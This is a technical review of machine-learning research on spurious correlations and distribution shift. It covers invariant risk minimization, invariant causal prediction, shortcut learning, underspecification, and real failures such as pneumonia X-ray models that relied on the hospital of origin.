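# Spurious correlations and distribution shift: the causal and invariance papers of 2016 to 2022

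## Why a correlation that helps in training can fail in use

Machine learning models learn statistical regularities from a collection of examples and use them to predict a label, such as the species in a photograph or the diagnosis behind a set of test results. Some of these regularities hold only under the conditions in which the examples were collected, and a model that relies on them can do well in every test its makers run and then fail elsewhere. Researchers usually call these unreliable regularities spurious correlations. Distribution shift occurs when the data a model is used on follow a different probability distribution from the data it learned from.

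Between 2016 and 2022, a series of papers tried to address the problem with causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what happens when someone changes a variable rather than just observing it. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015, published in a statistics journal in 2016), Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen looked for the causes of a variable by searching for relations that stay the same across experiments. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021), Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues studied what is required for a prediction to stay the same when an irrelevant attribute of the input changes. These papers share a set of concepts but differ in some of their terminology.

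### Ordinary training and the assumption behind it

Arjovsky and colleagues begin with a thought experiment. Someone trains an image classifier on photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so the classifier can get nearly all the training pictures right by checking the colour of the landscape. Then it meets a cow on a sandy beach and gets it wrong. (Real models have failed in much the same way.)

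In a narrow sense, training worked as intended. The standard procedure, empirical risk minimization (ERM), chooses the model with the lowest average loss on the pooled training data, where the loss measures how wrong a prediction is. The aim is to minimize the risk, which is the expected loss on a fresh example. The average training loss is a good estimate of the risk if the training examples and the fresh ones are drawn independently from the same distribution. Pictures of cows on beaches come from a different distribution, so a low training loss does not guarantee a low loss on them.

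To say anything about such cases one needs a notation for several distributions at once. An environment, written $e$, is one source or condition of data collection: a hospital, a year, a country, an experiment. Every environment has the same variables, an input $X$ and a label $Y$, but its own distribution over them, and so a predictor $f$ has a separate risk in each:

$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\right]$$

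Here $\ell$ is the loss and $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value. ERM minimizes the average of these risks over the training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues want to minimize the largest risk over a much bigger set that includes environments nobody has sampled yet. The largest risk depends heavily on which environments are in that set.

Differences between environments can also show which correlations are unreliable. Suppose that 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on green pasture, and 90% in another's. The rule "green means cow" then identifies 80% of the cows in the first country and 90% in the second, while the shape of the animal works equally well in both. This difference suggests that the background is an unreliable cue. Pooling the data removes this evidence, and so does the common practice of shuffling examples before splitting them into training and test sets. The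 makers of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, took images from different writers under different conditions and mixed them so that both sets would contain similar writers. That made the test fair but erased the record of what varies from writer to writer.

### The failure in numbers

Arjovsky and colleagues also give a three-variable example in which ERM fails. The example is a structural equation model, which has one equation per variable. Each equation gives its variable as a function of the variable's direct causes, called its causal parents, and some noise. The equations use an arrow instead of an equals sign because they run only from causes to effects.

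$$X_1 \leftarrow N(0, s), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + N(0, s), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + N(0, 1)$$

$N(0, s)$ stands for normally distributed noise with mean zero and variance $s$. $X_1$ could be exposure to a toxin, $Y$ the severity of an illness, and $X_2$ the reading of an instrument that responds to the illness. The task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$. The two training environments have $s = 10$ and $s = 20$.

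Both inputs are noisy versions of $Y$. The exposure, $X_1$, differs from $Y$ by noise of variance $s$, and the instrument, $X_2$, by noise of variance 1. Least squares gives more weight to the input with less noise, so the best weights within a single environment are $1/(s+1)$ on $X_1$ and $s/(s+1)$ on $X_2$. (The paper's 2019 text has $\sigma$ in its formulas in place of the variance $\sigma^2$, here called $s$; the 2020 revision corrects this.) Pooling equal amounts of data from the two environments gives the same variances and covariances as a single environment with $s = 15$, so ERM gives weights of 1/16 on $X_1$ and 15/16 on $X_2$.

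With those weights, the prediction misses $Y$ by 1/16 of the noise in $Y$ and 15/16 of the noise in $X_2$, so the expected squared error is $(s + 225)/256$. At $s = 10$ that is about 0.92. The lowest possible error there is 10/11, or about 0.91, so pooling raises ERM's error by only about 0.01. When the instrument changes, the expected squared errors are as follows.

| Environment | Pooled weights (1/16, 15/16) | $X_1$ alone | Always predict 0 |
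|---|---|---|---|
| $s = 10$, as in training | 0.92 | 10 | 20 |
| $s = 20$, as in training | 0.96 | 20 | 40 |
| $s = 10$, $X_2$ is pure noise | 19.7 | 10 | 20 |
| $s = 10$, $X_2 = -Y$ + noise | 73.6 | 10 | 20 |

The pooled rule does about as well as knowing nothing if the instrument breaks, and far worse if the instrument's scale is reversed. Arjovsky and colleagues also allow an environment in which $X_2$ equals one million regardless of $Y$, where the squared error is around 880 billion. More data from the two training environments would not reduce these errors, because an infinite amount of it would give the same weights, 1/16 and 15/16.

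Predicting with $X_1$ alone gives an error of 10 in every row with $s = 10$. If $X_2$ can change in any way, the error of any rule that puts weight on it has no upper limit. The argument for using $X_1$ alone is that it has the smallest error among the rules that ignore $X_2$, but this argument depends on $X_2$ being able to change in any way. Suppose that in use $X_2$ equals some number $c$ times $Y$, plus the usual noise, with $s$ at 10. The pooled rule then still beats $X_1$ alone as long as $c$ stays between roughly 0.31 and 1.75. Dropping $X_2$ protects against large changes in it, but gives an error of 10 where the pooled rule could have given 0.92. Whether that protection is worth the larger error depends on what one expects to happen to the instrument, which the training data do not show.

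### Interventions, parents and two ways to get a non-causal association

Changing the instrument is an example of an intervention, which is a change to one or more structural equations that leaves the others as they were. The two inputs behave so differently because only $X_1$ appears in the equation for $Y$. That equation still holds if the distribution of $X_1$ changes or if $X_2$ is changed in any way. Predicting $Y$ from $X_2$ means using the third equation, which gives $X_2$ in terms of $Y$, in reverse. The best weight for doing so, $s/(s + \tfrac{1}{2})$ when $X_2$ is the only input, depends on how much $Y$ varies and on how the instrument works, so it changes when either of them does.

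Peters and colleagues prove the general version for linear models. The distribution of a target variable given all of its causal parents stays the same under interventions on any of the other variables, provided that nobody intervenes on the target itself. The invariance can fail if a parent is left out, and there may be nothing stable left to learn if an intervention changes how the target comes about. Econometricians have known the underlying idea as autonomy since the 1940s. Arjovsky and colleagues relax the ban on intervening on the target slightly by letting the noise in $Y$ grow or shrink within limits, as it does between $s = 10$ and $s = 20$, as long as the average of $Y$ given its parents stays the same.

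In the toxin example, the fragile input is an effect of the label. Grass is not an effect of being a cow in that sense, and cases like it require two further notions, confounding and selection, which Veitch and colleagues illustrate with online reviews. Confounding means that an unobserved common cause affects both variables. Suppose a model predicts from the text of a product review whether readers will vote it helpful. If people who review books are more upbeat than people who review clothing, and book buyers also give more helpful votes, then cheerful wording will correlate with helpful votes even if cheerfulness doesn't make a review more helpful. Selection means that an example enters the data only if it meets a condition that depends on both variables. Suppose a data set includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies have that many but only excellent horror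 films do, the sample will show a link between genre and rating that may not exist among all films.

Confounding and selection produce associations that can change suddenly even if the underlying causal relationships stay the same. This can happen when a shop starts selling more clothes, or when a company applies its model to every film instead of only the popular ones. The association between cows and pastures comes from selection, since photographers found most of the cows in pastures.

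### Predicting effects from causes, and causes from effects

In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) asked whether the direction of causation matters to a learning algorithm. They start from the known correlation between storks and human births. A model may predict a region's birth rate quite well from its storks, but a politician can't use it to judge whether bringing in more storks would raise the birth rate.

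They then reduce the problem to two variables, a cause and an effect with no unobserved confounder, and add one assumption: the mechanism that turns the cause into the effect carries no information about the distribution of the cause. Their example is the splicing of genetic sequences, where the basic machinery may well be the same in many species whose genomes have quite different statistics. Under this assumption, whether a correlation learned in training holds in use depends on whether the model's input is the cause or the effect.

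Predicting an effect from its cause is called causal prediction. In this case, a change in the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, gives no reason to expect a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, the distribution of the label given the input. Statisticians call a change in $P(X)$ alone covariate shift. It is comparatively benign, but a model can still make errors under it, because a model fitted to limited data may have learned a simple function that is accurate only where the training inputs were dense.

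When the input is an effect of the label, the task is called anti-causal prediction. In handwriting recognition, for example, the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image. $P(X \mid Y)$, which describes what people's sevens look like, stays stable. But the model must estimate $P(Y \mid X)$, which by Bayes' rule equals $P(X \mid Y)P(Y)/P(X)$ and so changes when the label frequencies change. If sevens become rare, an ambiguous stroke is more likely to be a 1, even though nobody's handwriting has changed. This change in label frequencies is called prior probability shift. The remedy is to model $P(X \mid Y)$ and redo the calculation with the new frequencies, if they are known.

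Schölkopf and colleagues proved no theorems, but they made a prediction that they could check against others' published results. Semi-supervised learning supplements the labelled examples with unlabelled inputs, which carry information only about $P(X)$. That information should be useless for learning $P(Y \mid X)$ in causal prediction but may help in anti-causal prediction. To check this, they used their own judgement to sort data sets from three earlier studies by causal direction. In the regression study, unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven anti-causal data sets (p = 0.0156, the smallest value the test can produce with seven cases) and made no significant difference on the nine causal ones (p = 0.65). The classification results were consistent with this, but only one of the eight data sets in one collection and three of the 26 in the other were causal. The researchers called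 the analysis preliminary. It modestly supports the assumption about causes and mechanisms, but it does not test how well models perform when the distribution shifts.

Researchers also disagree about which tasks are causal and which are anti-causal. In *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), Schölkopf recalled noticing that many classifiers seemed to solve anti-causal problems, in which the label causes the input. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) ends with a dialogue between two invented students, one of whom argues the opposite. He says that people label most image collections by looking at the pictures, so the pixels cause the label and the model imitates the annotators. The other student replies with an X-ray image whose label comes from a biopsy of the patient's tumour, not from someone looking at the image. Both seem right about their own cases. The direction depends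 on where the label came from, so the same X-ray can pose a causal problem with a radiologist's label and an anti-causal one with a biopsy's.

If the student is right about annotated pictures, the cow classifier fails for a different reason from the least-squares rule above. Anyone labelling a cow on a beach would write "cow", so the label given the complete picture is stable, but the training set has almost no cows on beaches. Many rules fit the pictures it does have, and training tends to settle on a simple one, such as the colour of the ground. Data from enough different places would fix this, but not the toxin example, where even a perfect estimate of the best rule for the training environments is the wrong rule for a new one.

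### What people mean by "spurious"

In ordinary statistical usage, a correlation between two variables is spurious if neither causes the other and the link comes from chance or a third variable. The papers on distribution shift mostly use the word differently. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when they do not expect it to hold in the future as it has in the past. Veitch and colleagues use the word informally for a model's dependence on something in the input that "an analyst thinks shouldn't matter".

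It is easy to find correlations that are spurious under one of these definitions but not another. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides and moonlight. The tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon and neither affects the other, so their correlation is spurious by the textbook definition. It is also extremely dependable, and Arjovsky and colleagues would not object to a model that used it. Another example is a model that scores the sentiment of a sentence and gives a different score when the subject changes from a man to a woman. The pattern it learned might persist for decades, but most analysts would still want to remove it.

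In the toxin example, the illness causes the instrument reading, yet Arjovsky and colleagues call the correlation between them spurious because it is fragile. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), write of "invariant" and "environmental" features instead. In their model the label causes all the features, including those whose behaviour varies between environments, and they think it wrong to call the correlation between a cause and its effect spurious. Their terms seem better, but they have not replaced "spurious". *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, defines a spurious attribute as one that is associated with the label but "non-predictive" of it, which makes sense only if the attribute fails to predict the label in some other data.

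Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine learning papers to find out how researchers define a spurious correlation. Only 12 of the papers, or 4%, relied on a causal definition. Others called a correlation spurious because it does not generalize to new data (44%), is irrelevant to the task (36%), does harm (28%) or would not be used by a human (18%); a paper could count more than once. Bell and Wang also criticize researchers who appeal to generalization for rarely naming the distributions they want to generalize to. No correlation survives every conceivable shift, so "generalize" has no definite meaning unless those distributions are named. A loose working definition that covers most of these uses is a dependence between input and label that the analyst does not expect, or does not want, the model to rely on in use.

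### Three things that can stay equal across environments

The alternative to defining the bad correlations is to define the good ones, as those that stay the same. But there is more than one thing to hold equal. Modern models compute a representation of the input, written $\Phi(X)$, and make the final prediction from that. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, set out the requirements that different methods place on it. Three of them are conditions on probability distributions, for any two environments $e$ and $e'$:

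- The distribution of the features is equal: $P^e(\Phi(X)) = P^{e'}(\Phi(X))$.
- The distribution of the label given the features is equal: $P^e(Y \mid \Phi(X)) = P^{e'}(Y \mid \Phi(X))$.
- The distribution of the features given the label is equal: $P^e(\Phi(X) \mid Y) = P^{e'}(\Phi(X) \mid Y)$.

The three conditions conflict when the label is yes or no and "yes" is more common in one environment than in the other. A feature that carries some but not perfect information about the label can then meet at most one of them. If the distribution of the feature and the distribution of the label given the feature were both the same in the two environments, "yes" would have to be equally common in both. If the distribution of the feature given the label were the same, the difference in how common "yes" is would change the distribution of the feature and, by Bayes' rule, the odds of "yes" for a given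 value of the feature, so neither of the other two conditions would hold.

Forcing the wrong quantity to be equal across environments can make a model less accurate. In an appendix, Arjovsky and colleagues consider two environments that differ only in how common the positive label is, 50% in one and 90% in the other. A method that forces the features to have the same distribution in both also forces the model to answer "positive" equally often in both. If it answers "positive" half the time, as it should in the first environment, it can be right at most 60% of the time in the second, because out of every 100 cases it can get only 50 of the 90 positives and all 10 negatives right. (The paper gives this maximum as 20%, which looks like a mistake.) A model trained on the first environment without this constraint could have worked just as well in the second.

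Wang and Veitch argue that the appropriate invariance condition depends on the causal structure. They assume that a nuisance factor affects the input and is associated with the label only through a confounder, whose distribution varies between environments. They then ask what stays constant for the features of the input that the nuisance does not affect. Their anti-causal example is a model that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease in clinics with different lighting. The disease damages blood vessels at the same rate everywhere, so the distribution of the features given the label stays the same. In a second example, the input is a broad set of medical tests, some measuring causes of the disease and others its effects, and patient demographics confound all of these variables. Here the distribution of the label given the features stays the same, and the stable features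 are the label's causal parents. In a third example, which concerns product reviews and helpful votes, the confounder acts on the label directly, and only the distribution of the features is guaranteed to stay the same.

The toxin example shows how easy it is to pick the wrong condition. The distributions of $X_1$, $X_2$ and every weighted sum of the two change between $s = 10$ and $s = 20$. The average of $Y$ given $X_1$ is the same in both environments but its spread is not, so $X_1$ passes the test of an equal label given the features only in its weaker form, which compares averages. The distribution of $X_2$ given $Y$ is the same in both, because nobody has changed the instrument yet, while the distribution of $X_1$ given $Y$ differs. A method that searched these two environments for features with a constant distribution given the label would therefore keep the instrument reading and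 discard the exposure.

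## How the failure was documented in real models

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) includes a real photograph of a cow on a beach. It is one of three cow pictures the paper used to test Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service. Clarifai labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence, but its top five labels for the cow on the beach were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". Three pictures are weak evidence, but between 2018 and 2020 several groups measured the failure more carefully in wildlife photographs, chest X-rays and text. Their results apply to the models of those years, which were much smaller than today's.

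### Animals in unfamiliar places

Biologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, which take a picture when something warm or moving passes. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the shot. Beery and colleagues took 57,868 images from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, showing 15 kinds of animal. They trained a standard image classifier on pictures from ten cameras. Then they tested it on pictures that the same ten cameras took on alternate days, and on pictures from nine other cameras in the same region. (The last camera helped them decide when to stop training.)

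The classifier got 19.1% of the pictures wrong at the familiar cameras and 41.0% at the new ones. When the researchers cropped each picture to the animal, the errors fell to 8.1% and 19.6%. Training on more pictures from the same places barely helped. Accuracy at new cameras was 80.6% with a quarter of the cropped images, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. The two test sets had a similar overall mix of species, so differences in the mix probably don't explain the gap.

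It is less clear what the classifier relied on. Cropping the images halved the gap between familiar and new cameras, from 22 to 11 percentage points, but the error rate still more than doubled at new cameras. Cropping should have closed most of the gap if the background were the whole explanation. A crop still keeps a little of the background, as well as the lighting, the viewing angle and the quirks of the camera, and any of these could matter. The drop also depended on the task. Models trained to locate animals in the frame lost only 6 or 7 points on a standard detection score (from about 77 to 71) at new cameras, and about one point when they could use several frames in a row.

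*WildIng* (2026) still uses these images, along with photographs from the African savanna, to test how a change of region affects a wildlife recognition model.

### Pneumonia and the hospital it came from

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues came much closer to identifying the cue. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and Indiana University. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana. They scored models by the AUC, which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

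A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals and 0.815 at Indiana. The 0.931 is misleading even for the two training hospitals, because the network scored only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, about the same as networks trained on just one of them. Most of the extra performance came from ranking X-rays from one hospital against X-rays from the other. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia cases in the two collections but only 20% of the other images, so ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one gives an AUC of 0.861 using only the hospital of origin.

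To use this rule, a network has to recognise the hospital. Zech and colleagues trained another network to do this, and it misidentified the hospital for only 14 of the 30,450 test X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have helped much, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with 95% certainty.

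They then manipulated the correlation directly by drawing five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In each set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
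| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did in internal tests and the worse it did at Indiana. Since nothing else about the sampling changed, this is good evidence that the network used the hospital as a cue. It is also a clear case of confounding, because the hospital affects both how the X-ray looks and how likely the patient is to have pneumonia.

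The exact size of the loss at Indiana is uncertain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, and the 95% confidence interval around the 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885. Networks trained on a single hospital did significantly worse at the other training hospital but showed no significant loss at Indiana. Mount Sinai's labels also followed a looser standard than those at the other two hospitals, because the program that read its radiology reports counted a case as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

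Training and using a model at a single hospital doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays from the inpatient wards from those from the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers discovered only afterwards that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers. They also mention a cue that might hold up at every hospital and still be useless. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a model could learn to detect the tube. It would then miss emergency department patients who have not been treated yet.

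### Equal test scores, different models

The hospital helped to predict pneumonia in the pooled data, so any method that aims for the best score on that data can improve its score by using it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure. They argue that failures also commonly occur because the training data don't settle which of several rules to use. A training pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different models that all do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Which one it returns then depends on arbitrary details, and the usual test on held-out data doesn't reveal whether it is a bad one.

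One of their examples is a textbook model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow exponentially at a rate of

$$\beta - \frac{1}{D},$$

where $\beta$ is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal this difference and nothing else. For instance, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$. The two forecasts agree for the first weeks. At the peak, though, about 30% of the population is infected under the first and less than 5% under the second.

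D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same thing in neural networks by retraining a model many times and changing only the random seed, which determines such things as the initial weights. They checked that the copies had nearly equal accuracy on the ordinary test, then gave them stress tests, which cover conditions the ordinary test leaves out. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and 30 of BiT, a larger one first trained on a much bigger set of images. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

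| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test pictures (ImageNet) | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| The same, heavily pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| The same, with altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Objects in varied settings and positions (ObjectNet) | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied about 24 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures did not reliably predict its accuracy on corrupted ones.

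The medical results are similar but weaker. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on pictures from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test (p = 0.007). For a network that classifies skin conditions, the researchers checked four skin types separately and found more variation than chance would explain in only one (p = 0.03). They call that analysis exploratory, which seems right.

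D'Amour and colleagues also trained BERT, a language model widely used at the time, five times from scratch and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did about equally well on the standard test, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. The researchers then checked, for many professions, whether a model rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking". The correlation between these ratings and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so how heavily a model relied on gender stereotypes depended partly on the random seed.

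Still, the seed explains only a small part of the failure on images. All 50 copies of ResNet-50 did badly on pixelated pictures. Their average accuracy fell by 56 points, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points between copies. Some of that fall was inevitable because pixelation destroys information, but BiT's 55.5% shows that much of it was avoidable. D'Amour and colleagues say that changing the seed is a conservative way to explore the possible models. Even so, if the choice between equally good rules were purely luck, one would expect some copies to learn a robust rule. None came close, so something must push them all in a similar direction.

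### Shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many of these failures are the same phenomenon. A model that has learned a shortcut does well on its training examples and on new ones from the same distribution, whereas an overfitted model does badly on the new ones. The shortcut model fails only when conditions change in a way that would leave the intended rule still working.

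"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" (2020) demonstrates the failure with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, every star was in the top right or bottom left, and every moon was in one of the other two corners. At least three rules fit these pictures: shape, number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) and location. Nothing in the training data showed that shape was the intended rule, and the network learned location. It did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes.

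Geirhos and colleagues explain the choice by a "Principle of Least Effort", which says that networks learn whichever working solution is easiest. Which solution is easiest depends on the architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimisation method. For example, a convolutional network, which detects the same patterns everywhere in a picture, could not have used the location shortcut. This explanation predicts little unless researchers can measure how easy a solution is before seeing which one the network learns. Geirhos and colleagues accept that researchers don't yet understand what makes a solution easy, and they list this among the tasks for the field.

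Geirhos and colleagues found examples in many areas. BERT used cue words such as "not" to pick out the correct line of argument in a debate, and its performance fell to chance when researchers removed these cues from the data. Image classifiers identify a cat as an elephant if it has an elephant's skin texture. Geirhos and colleagues therefore want tests under distribution shift to become routine, and they warn against crediting a model with an ability like "object recognition" when a shortcut would explain the result just as well.

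"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" sometimes overstates its case. It says the pneumonia network predicted reasonably well "without learning much about pneumonia at all", but the network scored 0.815 at Indiana, a hospital it had never seen, so it must have learned something about lungs. Still, the hospital cue greatly inflated its internal score, which is a serious problem.

### Why training uses a feature it doesn't need

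An animal's shape is enough to determine the label, unlike the exposure in the toxin example, yet the cow classifier still relies on the background. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) investigated why in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, using tasks they made as easy as possible. The reliable feature completely determines the label and has the same distribution in every environment. The spurious feature takes only two values in training and, within each class, is unrelated to the reliable one. The model also receives the two features separately, so it doesn't have to untangle them.

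"Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization" studies linear classifiers, which compute a weighted sum of the features and choose a class by its sign. Even on easy tasks, two mechanisms can lead such a classifier to use the spurious feature.

#### Geometric skew

When a straight boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent with the usual losses tends towards the max-margin classifier if it runs long enough. This classifier's boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example, and its weights are the smallest that give every example a score of at least 1 in the correct direction.

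Suppose that each picture has a shape value, which is positive for cows and negative for camels and further from zero the clearer the animal is. The background is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The training set has 1,000 animals on their usual background (cows on grass, camels on sand) and ten on the other one. The least clear animals among the 1,000 have shape values of 0.5 and −0.5, and the least clear among the ten have 5 and −5. (These numbers are made up for illustration.)

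A classifier that used only the shape would need a weight of 2 on it, to bring the 0.5 up to 1. A classifier could instead put a weight of 0.4 on the shape and 0.8 on the background. The least clear cow on grass would then score 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.8 = 1, and the least clear cow on sand would score 0.4 × 5 − 0.8 = 1.2. Every training animal meets the required margin, and the size of the weights is $\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.8^2}$, or about 0.89, instead of 2. The max-margin classifier therefore uses the background, and it misclassifies any new cow on sand with a shape value below 2 as a camel.

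The example works only if the least clear animal in the small group is clearer than the least clear one in the large group. That can happen simply because the group is small. Among 1,000 cows, a few will be half hidden or facing away, while among ten there may be none. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect that this is the reason but don't prove it. They did find, on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, that the weights needed to separate the classes grow with the number of training pictures.

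Taking that as given, they prove limits on the spurious weight. Let $r$ be the size of the weights needed to classify the small group by the reliable features alone, divided by the size needed for the whole training set. If the spurious feature is +1 or −1, its weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

In the example, $r$ is 0.2/2 = 0.1, so the weight must lie between 0.37 and 9. Its actual value is 0.8. As the small group gets rarer, $r$ approaches 0 and the lower limit approaches 1. Reversing the background then lowers a score by about 2, enough to turn a score of 1 into −1. When the two groups need equally large weights, $r$ is close to 1 and the upper limit falls to 0.

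Similar reasoning may explain some odder failures. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted most of their cat and dog photographs blue and the rest green, regardless of the animal. A network trained on these photographs lost roughly 20 points of accuracy or more when all the test pictures were green. The tint had no visible correlation with the label, but they found a hidden correlation between the label and a component of the difference between two colour channels.

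#### Statistical skew

If every animal is equally clear, with a shape value of exactly 1 or −1, the max-margin classifier ignores the background, however strong the correlation. But real training stops after a finite time, and if 90% of the animals are on their usual background, the classifier will still put some weight on the background.

The weights start at zero, so every example initially contributes a gradient of the same size. All the examples move the shape weight in the same direction, but 90% move the background weight one way and 10% move it the other, so its net gradient is 0.8 times as large. As the model fits the examples better, their gradients shrink, and the weight it placed on the background early in training is corrected more and more slowly.

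For the exponential loss, which penalises an example by $e^{-\text{score}}$, this case has an exact solution. After training for a time $t$, the weights are

$$w_{\text{background}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1 + 1.8t}{1 + 0.2t}, \qquad w_{\text{shape}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\big[(1 + 1.8t)(1 + 0.2t)\big].$$

The background weight rises to about 1.1 and stays there. Its relative influence falls only because the shape weight keeps growing, which happens very slowly. The background weight is 46% of the shape weight at $t = 10$, 17% at $t = 1{,}000$ and 8% at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. Nagarajan and colleagues prove more generally that, without geometric skew, the influence of the spurious feature relative to the reliable one shrinks in proportion to $1/\ln t$, and that it shrinks more slowly when the correlation is stronger. If there is no correlation in training, the spurious feature gets no weight.

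In this small example, the leftover weight causes no errors by itself, because the shape still outweighs the background in all four combinations. It can cause errors if the background cue is stronger in use than in training (about six times as strong, at $t = 1{,}000$) or if the animals are harder to make out.

Geometric and statistical skew are hard to separate in a real network because a rare group usually produces both. Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each picture in a set, one with an added cue that agreed with the label and one with a cue that contradicted it. They then duplicated the agreeing pictures until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so the geometry stayed the same. Networks trained on the ten-to-one data relied more on the cue than networks trained on the balanced data, both for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10. By the same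 logic, duplicating the rare examples until the groups are balanced should remove the statistical skew but leave the geometric skew.

The account is nearly complete for linear classifiers on these easy tasks, because Nagarajan and colleagues also show that a classifier doesn't rely on the spurious feature when both skews are absent. For deep networks, they show that the mechanisms can operate in images altered for the experiments, but it remains unclear how much of the failure in ordinary photographs these mechanisms explain. The mechanisms don't fully explain the pneumonia case, where the hospital added information that the lungs alone didn't provide.

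Nguyen, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Spurious Correlations*, interpreted existing training methods as remedies for the two skews and tested them on several image datasets. Some methods need a group label for every training picture, such as "cow on sand", but the group labels in the standard benchmarks did not capture all the spurious correlations present. Other methods train without group labels but still use a validation set to choose the final model, and Nguyen and colleagues consider the assumptions built into that set unrealistic. For example, choosing a model by its accuracy on cows on beaches requires knowing beforehand that beaches are a problem. They found that changing which shifts the validation set represents could affect how well the methods performed.

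## Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016): finding causes by testing for invariance

Peters and colleagues proposed invariant causal prediction (ICP), which, unlike some other methods, does not require anyone to know beforehand which cue is unreliable. It needs measurements of the same variables in at least two environments, and it looks for variables whose relation to the target stays the same in all of them. ICP aims to find the causes of the target. Other researchers later adapted the idea for a different goal, predicting the target well.

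With their idea of autonomy, econometricians reasoned from causes to stable relations. Bühlmann (2020), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, writes that until recently researchers had not considered the reverse, inferring causes from stable relations. He suspects that they began to do so because large data sets make it much easier to check whether a relation is stable.

### The assumption

Suppose there are $p$ measured variables, $X_1$ to $X_p$, and a target $Y$. Peters and colleagues assume that there is a subset $S^*$ of the variables, and one list of coefficients $\gamma^*$ that are non-zero only for the variables in $S^*$, such that in every environment $e$

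$$Y^e = \mu + X^e\gamma^* + \varepsilon^e, \qquad \varepsilon^e \sim F_\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon^e \text{ independent of } X^e_{S^*}.$$

Here $\mu$ is a constant and $\varepsilon^e$ is noise. The coefficients and the noise distribution $F_\varepsilon$ must be the same in every environment, but the distribution of the $X$ variables can differ in any way.

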